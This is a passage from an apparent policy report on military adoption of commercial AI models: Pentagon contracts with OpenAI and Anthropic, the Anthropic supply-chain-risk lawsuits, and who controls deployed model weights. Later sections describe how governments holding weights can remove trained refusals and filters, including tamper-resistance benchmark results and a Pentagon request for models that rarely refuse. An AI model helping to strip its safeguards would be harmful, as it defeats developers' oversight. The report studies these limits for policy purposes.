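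OpenAI announced three red lines of its own in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026). One is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language is narrower, saying that the system will not "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after approval, so it is unclear how often Department policy requires human control.

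OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published clause on autonomous weapons gives no date, though the next sentence, on testing, cites the 2023 version of the directive. OpenAI also relies on running the models only in the cloud, because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This restriction does not prevent a model in a data center from writing target lists.

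On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published more general principles for national security work. It will not support systems that identify, select and engage targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits that people have set. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration, but they do not have to decide on every action. OpenAI applies heightened scrutiny to targeting but does not ban it. This wording doesn't clearly exclude a weapon that picks its own targets for an hour inside an area that an informed commander has marked.

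The accompanying post, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), repeats the February red lines and calls them consistent with the principles. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described OpenAI as barring the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. That is a fair summary of the post, but the principles are less restrictive.

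Over two and a half years, OpenAI went from excluding a customer to requiring a certain quality of human judgment. The old rule was crude, but anyone could apply it without the interpretation that the new one needs. OpenAI compares this process of interpretation to common law, in which decisions on individual cases gradually clarify a rule. Unlike courts, which publish their decisions, OpenAI commits only to sharing its precedents within the company.

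A company that keeps firm exclusions may also lose business. The June 2026 presidential memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

### Approval in seconds

Israel's Lavender system scores people as possible threats and passes its suggestions to a human. In 2024 +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm the target was male. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts have to examine each target independently.

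If the report is right, a reviewer could approve 180 people in an hour and still formally be the one who selected them. Under the American definitions, a weapon that then struck those people would be semi-autonomous. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that such systems automate targeting even though they fall outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon. By the test of what happens to the output, Lavender is a weapons use however long the review takes, though the length of the review is relevant to whether that use is acceptable.

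There is little public evidence on how much difference a human reviewer makes. Critics of decision-support tools worry about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and *Stop Saying "AI"* adds action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something over waiting. Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. This suggests that training reviewers could help, but the participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, without the pressure that officers face in a war.

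A better measurement would need an army's own records of how often reviewers rejected a suggested target, how often they were right, and whether more time changed their decisions. Armies rarely publish these records. OpenAI's principles require review to be meaningful "in practice, not merely formal". OpenAI warns that reviewers may defer to the system, lack the time to assess its output, or be unable to understand it.

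An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, provides some evidence on whether the Pentagon would notice a failure. It covered ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. The GAO surveyed one official from each project, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten positions.

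The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. The survey suggests that the Pentagon isn't well prepared to find out whether reviewers are letting bad strikes through, though it doesn't show that this is happening.

### Data that anyone can buy

Companies sell records of where phones have been, what people have bought and which websites they have visited. An agency may be able to buy these records lawfully even if it would need a warrant to collect them itself. In the past, somebody had to read them, which limited how many people an agency could watch, but a general model could go through all the records.

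An "any lawful use" clause would seem to permit this if the purchase and the analysis were both legal. American officials have interpreted the law generously before, defending the bulk collection of phone metadata (who called whom and for how long) on the grounds that it had weaker privacy protection than the calls themselves. "Mass surveillance" is also hard to define. Emelia Probasco of CSET told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". Asaro thinks that any mass data collection handed to an AI is mass surveillance in a simple sense.

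OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon shows how much wording can matter. The February version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but it could be argued that commercially available data are not private. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired personal information. The Pentagon also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use the service without a new agreement.

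That settles the most obvious case but leaves some doubt about a search for foreign spies that happens to process millions of Americans' records, because the new language covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Still, once negotiators had identified a large gap, they closed it within days of the announcement.

### Defensive cyber work

A military cyber team may use the same exploit for support, intelligence or weapons purposes. It can attack its own network to find weaknesses (support), break into an adversary's server to monitor the adversary's planning (intelligence), or break in to shut the server down (weapons). Examining the exploit won't show which use is under way, but whether the system's owner gave permission usually distinguishes the test from the other two.

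The owner's permission is a less useful test when attackers work through someone else's computers. If a team enters a hijacked hospital server in a neutral country to stop an attack, its purpose is defensive even though the owner hasn't agreed. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover such cases because it excludes cyber capabilities.

OpenAI rejects a categorical line between offense and defense because the same operation can count as either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. It instead asks whether a use fits its other principles. Yet it evidently finds the category of defense clear enough to describe what it sells, since it presents its cyber partnerships with countries such as Japan, Poland and Australia as work in "critical defensive areas".

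### Treaties and bills

The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty since 2017. The group's latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by the end of that year. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban. But the group works by consensus, so any member can block a text, and it had produced no binding treaty by autumn 2026.

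The group's drafts have described autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, as weapons that can identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention. A treaty based on that description would probably not cover software that suggests targets for a person to approve.

US Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), from her office, describes bans on firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization" and on using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. The bill's language, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, is softer, prohibiting killing with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". An approved weapon might meet that standard even if no one authorized the individual shot.

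A Senate committee has since tried to specify what appropriate judgment involves. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the text the committee put into its annual defense bill in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, step in and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and track failures and near misses. Those records could supply some of the missing evidence on human review. The text would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

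None of this was law by mid-November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate had not taken up its own, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both versions expire if Congress doesn't enact a final bill by 3 January 2027. The text may well return, because Jack Reed, who would probably be the next chair of the Senate committee, helped write the bill on which most of the committee's AI language is based.

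### Are the lines worth drawing?

A senior administration official complained to Axios of a "considerable gray area" around Anthropic's exclusions and said it was unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with the company. Asaro told Scientific American that this complaint could mean either that surveillance really is impossible to define in the age of AI or that officials want to do the prohibited things and prefer not to say so.

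More general systems make these uses harder to separate. Today a person usually decides whether to ask for a repair schedule or a target list. But an officer could tell an AGI to keep a brigade supplied, and it might plan the convoys, study satellite images of the road, find an enemy gun within range and recommend destroying it. One instruction would have led from support through intelligence to weapons use without anyone deciding to move from one to the next.

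The opposing view is that rules can work even if some cases are hard, because the central cases are clear. Tax authorities, for example, distinguish business trips from holidays, although many trips combine the two. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office argues that some military decisions must stay with people regardless of how well AI might make them. The clearest example is launching a nuclear weapon, which people are unlikely to confuse with support work such as processing pensions.

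This view seems right about the extremes. A rule that allowed truck maintenance and forbade target selection would settle many cases without argument. The hard cases are mostly between intelligence assessment and target nomination, where armies probably have the most to gain from a general model. A company could avoid them by refusing all intelligence work on foreign forces, much as OpenAI's old policy avoided them by banning military use altogether, but it would lose some harmless work and a good deal of money.

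A company also has to know what its customer is doing. Claude has run inside Palantir's systems on classified networks, and Scientific American doubts that anyone at Anthropic could say precisely where analysis ends and targeting begins in those systems.

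## What happened when the Pentagon bought commercial general-purpose models

Since 2024 the Pentagon has adopted several general-purpose models that private companies developed mainly for civilian customers, without a defense agency in charge. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether such a system can stay civilian. If a general system is military whoever builds it, the armed forces should have started using these models quickly, and the developers' conditions should have made little difference. Those conditions should have had a noticeable effect if access and terms of use still decide the outcome.

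### The contracts of July 2025

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Much of what the public knows about this relationship comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the Pentagon.

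Anthropic was a willing supplier. It went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. Its usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not specify the missions, though it had said it wanted AI for work such as intelligence analysis and logistics. The ceilings were modest by Pentagon standards, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in a single fiscal year for the defense work of nine AI firms. The Bulletin also reported that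 the Pentagon now prefers Other Transaction Authority agreements, which are flexible deals that avoid a lot of red tape and, according to one expert, make it easy to do favors for particular companies.

The contract documents became public only after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted. The four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The prototypes later became the basis for tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

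The companies and the Pentagon also agreed to exchange information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military tasks and brief them on missions and threats, partly to inform what they developed next. In return, the companies would advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy, describe how they expected their models to develop, and take part in tabletop exercises. They would also forecast the risks of future models, which Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute considers a conflict of interest because the companies sell those models.

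Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents show engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contract language The Intercept quotes is broader. It mentions refining the companies' models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", and the redactions make it hard to know how much of the work involved weapons.

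The exchange of information makes this a less clean test. The Pentagon did not steer the original development of these models, but since mid-2025 it has had a chance to influence their successors. Hickey's point about Fairchild Semiconductor, that a company with military customers will tend to design for military needs, may come to apply here. It probably applies only weakly so far, because a contract worth at most $200 million over two years is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

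### GenAI.mil

The most visible result was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, launched in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the only model at first. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Grok and ChatGPT arrived on 31 August 2026.

The portal is approved for sensitive but not classified data. The Pentagon expects people to use its version of ChatGPT for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent filling out travel forms as one example. Nearly all of this is support use, and it shows how a military can adopt a general model on a huge scale without turning it into a weapon.

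ChatGPT reached the portal more than thirteen months after OpenAI won its contract, although the product had existed for years. That is much longer than the hours Vaynman and Volpe predict for conversion. But the delay may have come more from security approvals and negotiations than from adapting the model, and OpenAI had already agreed in February to put its models on classified networks.

### The argument over "any lawful use"

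Claude was supposed to join GenAI.mil as well. When talks began in the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the Pentagon and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two exclusions in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to run an autonomous weapon, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. If he is right, a contract that permits all lawful uses permits some that legislators never considered.

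On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule, instructing the department in a memorandum on AI strategy to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The passage is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic's request for an exception in its own contract thus became a request for an exception to a policy that covered all its competitors.

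A military operation also became part of the dispute. News reports said that American forces had used Claude in their operation against Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor that supports the military, questioning the use of Claude in an operation. Lin's account of his statement does not name the operation. She found nothing in the record showing what worried the executive or suggesting that Anthropic tried to stop anything. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei had assured it that the company did not object.

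### The threat to compel Anthropic

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and the Pentagon's affiliates, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

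As Lin pointed out in the order, the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as too dangerous to buy from and the other treats it as too important to do without. The government chose to exclude Anthropic, so no court in this dispute ruled on whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to force a company to supply an AI model on the government's terms.

Forcing Anthropic to lift its restrictions on the models the Pentagon already had would have required no engineering. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used those models nor change them. Forcing it to supply later models would be harder, because Anthropic has to train each new Claude, and a government can order people to work more easily than it can make them do their best. So the act is probably a better way to get a finished model than to get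 its successors.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He warned that if the company was not helpful during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, in effect threatening to make it keep supplying those agencies during that period.

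A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even non-military business. The Pentagon formally designated the company a risk on 3 March, under two statutes. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

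The military did not stop using Claude at once. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Hegseth's announcement had allowed up to six more months of service, though The Intercept presents this use as a breach of his ban. Anthropic's exclusions would not clearly have forbidden it either, as long as people made the final decisions. Bloomberg later asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know.

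### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI reportedly finalized its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed". An amended contract dated the same day provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside government staff, including at combatant commands, which direct American forces in the field. The government redacted the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

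In May the Pentagon announced a larger group of deals for AI on classified networks. DW listed seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and Oracle soon became the eighth. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* quotes the announcement as allowing "lawful operational use" and presumes that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. That is a reasonable guess, but the terms may differ, since the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) reports that one company said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of the companies had active contracts while others had only agreed to sign one.

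In the same week, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, partly because the secrecy could keep the company from learning about harmful uses, but Google went ahead with the work.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a clause of an updated OpenAI contract. The clause may never have taken effect, but a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI had accepted an expanded version of the contract with the same version number.

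OpenAI says that it rejected the clause, that the department agreed to remove it, and that Biddle received an early draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that Biddle's version was the final, signed contract. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told him to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into it. None of the documents released in the lawsuit was marked as a draft. It is therefore uncertain what OpenAI signed, but even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause. Officials evidently thought that a model trained for the public might hinder their work, and that they needed the developer's help to fix this.

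### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March. It had to bring the cases in different courts, and it won one and lost the other.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
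| Broadest act covered | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Free speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Due process claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

Lin held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage by hostile actors, which is different from a company openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The law obliged him to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

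On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The private negotiations had stayed cordial for months. Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and the sanctions came a day after Amodei's public statement. Trump and Hegseth also complained in their posts about the company's ideology and rhetoric. Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and repeated that it may choose any vendor.

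The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read FASCSA more broadly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" the product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". For the majority, the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

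The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech but found no link between that speech and the exclusion. It thought the Pentagon had removed Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. It also thought that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterward were fair enough.

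Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that FASCSA, like section 3252, requires malicious intent, so the Pentagon could not lawfully use it against Anthropic. She had already called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the argument in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because she was interpreting narrower words. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the facts. The D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to an operation. Lin discussed what seem to be the same two incidents and gave them little weight. In her account, the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,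 which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The objection was the executive's question to a software vendor. Lin's account is more convincing on these two points because it is more detailed, but a court that asks only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable needs less evidence than one looking for sabotage.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists many briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including ones from 149 former judges, from former service secretaries, and from employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities. The America First Policy Institute says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that it filed the only brief supporting the government. It makes a serious argument that officials who answer to the public should decide how to fight a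 war, and that a vendor that can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a risk even if it would never sabotage anything.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling was still in force in late November. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing, according to Foretek (2026), that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

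For now, the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defense work, while other federal agencies can still buy it. But Steptoe pointed out in October that the department had not yet posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly.

### What a company can refuse

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use FASCSA against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs. After these rulings, if a company trains its model to refuse weapons work, the Pentagon can argue that the training itself is a supply chain risk.

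But the penalty for posing such a risk is exclusion, which would harm a company that wanted nothing to do with the military only through the customers it might lose among defense contractors. The statute is a much greater threat to a company like Anthropic, which wants to do most military work and refuse a little of it. Under the current rulings, an American developer is probably safer keeping its model out of the Pentagon altogether than selling it with conditions. The main reason to doubt this is the Defense Production Act, which the government might again threaten to use if it needed the model badly enough.

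Still, Anthropic benefited from independent courts, which Chinese developers lack. Lin stopped the most sweeping sanction, the order to contractors, which was probably the one that mattered most to the company. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Did the terms make a difference?

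These events give considerable support to the view that separation is impossible. The military was using Claude within about a year of its public release, and all four leading American developers in the 2025 awards had agreed to build military prototypes. When Anthropic insisted on its exclusions, the Pentagon replaced it within weeks. One company's terms could not keep general-purpose AI away from the American military, and they would not have kept it away from surveillance or autonomous weapons if another supplier was willing to help.

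On the other hand, both sides would hardly have acted as they did if they thought the terms were meaningless. In February, a Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD denied that the department wanted either of the excluded uses. If that was true, the department gave up a model it thought highly of to be allowed to do things it did not plan to do. Anthropic risked billions of dollars to forbid them.

How much weight this deserves depends partly on which court was right about the motive. If the D.C. Circuit was right, senior officials considered the exclusions a real obstacle to military operations. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception, a delay no commander would want during an attack. If Lin was right, the harshest measures were punishment for speaking out and are weak evidence of how much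 the terms mattered. Even then, the two sides had spent three months trading drafts of a few sentences, which suggests that the terms mattered to both.

It's also possible that the Pentagon cared about who decides how the military uses a model, and not about any particular use. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over the military, and a government might refuse to give a supplier a veto even if it never expected the supplier to use it.

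All of this is evidence of what people believed about the terms. Direct evidence of their effect would be a case in which a contract stopped an officer from using a model as he wanted. No such case is public, and Anthropic would probably not have known about one. Outsiders can see the effect on access, since Claude never joined GenAI.mil and the Pentagon has been removing it from its other systems. So the terms helped keep one general-purpose model out of much military work, although Anthropic had not asked for that and the work went to its competitors.

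### Why an AGI might be different

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers with models of roughly similar quality. If a single company had the only AGI, the pressure to compel the company or take it over would be much greater, and Hegseth raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic even when he had alternatives. The company would also have more bargaining power than Anthropic did, so it isn't obvious whether the company or the Pentagon would have to give in.

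More capable AI would affect the arguments for Anthropic's two exclusions differently. Its case against autonomous weapons rested largely on Claude's mistakes. A system that made fewer mistakes than a soldier would weaken that argument, and the company would have to rely on a moral or political one. Its case against mass surveillance would get stronger, since a more capable system could be used to learn more from the same records.

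Nobody has built an equally capable model under a defense ministry from the start, so there is also no way to tell how much sooner or more aggressively the military would have used one. The best evidence on whether civilian origins matter would come from uses on classified networks, which the public knows least about.

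## Whether technical restrictions can bind a government that holds the weights

A company that serves a model from its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but a government with the weights on its own computers can run the model even if the company objects. Many arrangements for military AI lie between these extremes, and how effective the developer's restrictions are depends on the details of the arrangement.

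### Four custody arrangements

The developer can serve the model from its own machines, as it does for ordinary customers. It can run the model inside a classified cloud, meaning data centers that are closed to the public internet and staffed only by people with security clearances. It can deliver a copy of the weights for the government or a contractor to run. Or the government can train a model itself.

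| Control | Developer's own machines | Classified cloud run by the developer | Copy delivered to the government | Model the government trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Bind, and the developer can check | Bind, but breaches are harder to see | Bind on paper | None |
| Trained refusals | Last until the developer changes them | Last until the developer changes them | Last until the government retrains the model | Only those the government wants |
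| Filters | Developer runs them | Developer runs them, if the contract allows | Government can switch them off | Only those the government wants |
| Monitoring of use | Developer sees requests | Cleared developer staff may see some | Government monitors itself | Government monitors itself |
| Withdrawal of service or updates | Immediate | Possible, unless the government compels service | Later versions only | Nobody outside can withdraw anything |

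A developer's control over a deployed model probably depends more on who administers the system than on who owns the facility where it runs. Claude ran on classified networks through Anthropic's partners, and Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it had no visibility, technical means of control or "kill switch" after deployment. The Pentagon therefore had something close to a delivered copy. OpenAI's contract is cloud-only and places its engineers alongside government staff, which should give OpenAI more control, though the oversight terms remain secret.

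Contract terms can still apply after a government receives the weights, because they depend on law. But a developer that can't see the logs would have to learn of a breach from a whistleblower or a newspaper. A company that sues the US government for breach of contract also normally gets money rather than a court order to stop the breach.

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so a government that obtains the weights gets the refusals too. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after a developer releases a model's weights. But whoever holds the weights can usually remove such safeguards with further training. A government may not need to do so, because it can ask the developer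 for a more compliant version, as the Pentagon did in the "minimal refusal rates" clause that Biddle reported.

Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. The operator can switch them off, but they can still bind its staff, since a sergeant can't remove a filter that the ministry has decided to keep. Tse and colleagues think such add-ons help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users, even though anyone with the weights can bypass them.

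Monitoring use and withdrawing access work best when the developer runs the model and knows its customers. In its public statement on the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic says it shut down cyberattacks in which attackers sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party tried to misuse Claude. It also says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the party.

A developer's threat to withdraw its model is weaker when the customer has alternatives. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, though retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. If the government has its own copy of the weights, it can keep using that model, and the developer can withhold only later versions. Withholding them could matter a good deal while AI is improving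 quickly, since a two-year-old model might be far behind a rival's.

### Llama and the limits of a license

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and in 2024 its terms barred anyone from using them for military purposes, warfare or espionage. That November, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into a chatbot for military use. Meta said the use was unauthorized, but it couldn't cut off the researchers' access because they already had the weights, and it had little prospect of enforcing its terms in a Chinese court.

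Within days, Meta announced that US defense and national security agencies, and their contractors, could use Llama. Until then the ban had presumably restrained American contractors, who had lawyers and could be sued, more than it restrained the Chinese military. The chatbot was a research project, and nobody has shown that Chinese soldiers relied on it. The case is therefore better evidence about licenses than about how much Llama helped any army.

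A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once they are public, so Tse and colleagues want developers to do most of their work before release. They cite GLM-5.3, which Z.AI first gave to vetted security partners in controlled settings. Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release like this gives defenders some time to prepare before armies can download the model.

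### How long tamper-resistant safeguards last

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some innocent. Five of the models already had defenses against tampering. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised its score for harmful answers above 0.74 out of 1, while the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability.

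Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defenses to three models. None reliably withstood full-strength tampering, and some badly damaged the models. Two defenses cut the Llama models' scores on the general test from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent. Against much weaker tampering, one defense cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Most of the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

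Researchers usually measure how long a defense lasts in training steps, each of which is one adjustment of the model's weights. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that studies of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers tested such defenses, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

The filtered biology models of O'Brien and colleagues did better, resisting 10,000 training steps. Further training on unrelated text also failed to restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid a safeguard added after the main training. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested the same ones in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) and dispute whether the missing knowledge explains the models' resistance.

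A defense ministry could use far more computing power and make far more attempts than any of these researchers did, so even 10,000 steps would probably delay it only briefly.

A government that wants to keep a model's safeguards may still weaken them by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that further training on harmless material also made models more willing to give harmful answers. An army that trained its copy on maintenance manuals might weaken the model's refusals, and would have to retest it after each round of training to find out.

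### Splitting the key

Forethought's idea of splitting the key to an international AGI among several countries could also work inside one country. Suppose any three of five holders can unlock the weights. A president who controls three of the holders can simply order them to do it. But if the holders are the defense ministry, a legislative committee, a court, the national audit office and the developer, the ministry needs help from two bodies it doesn't control.

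Secret sharing splits the key needed to use a model among several holders, so that no group smaller than a set threshold can rebuild it. The law determines who the holders are and whether anyone can dismiss them, so a government that can replace them can override the arrangement. A high threshold makes collusion harder but lets a few holders block the model's use in an emergency.

A split key by itself controls only whether the model can run. Once the keyholders have unlocked the model for logistics, the key won't prevent someone from asking it for a target list. Whoever controls the data center might also copy the weights, because the computers need them in usable form to run the model. Engineers could try to prevent this by encrypting the weights and managing the encryption keys on the chips. Tse and colleagues find these methods promising but say nobody has demonstrated them on the largest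 models.

### Chips that enforce rules

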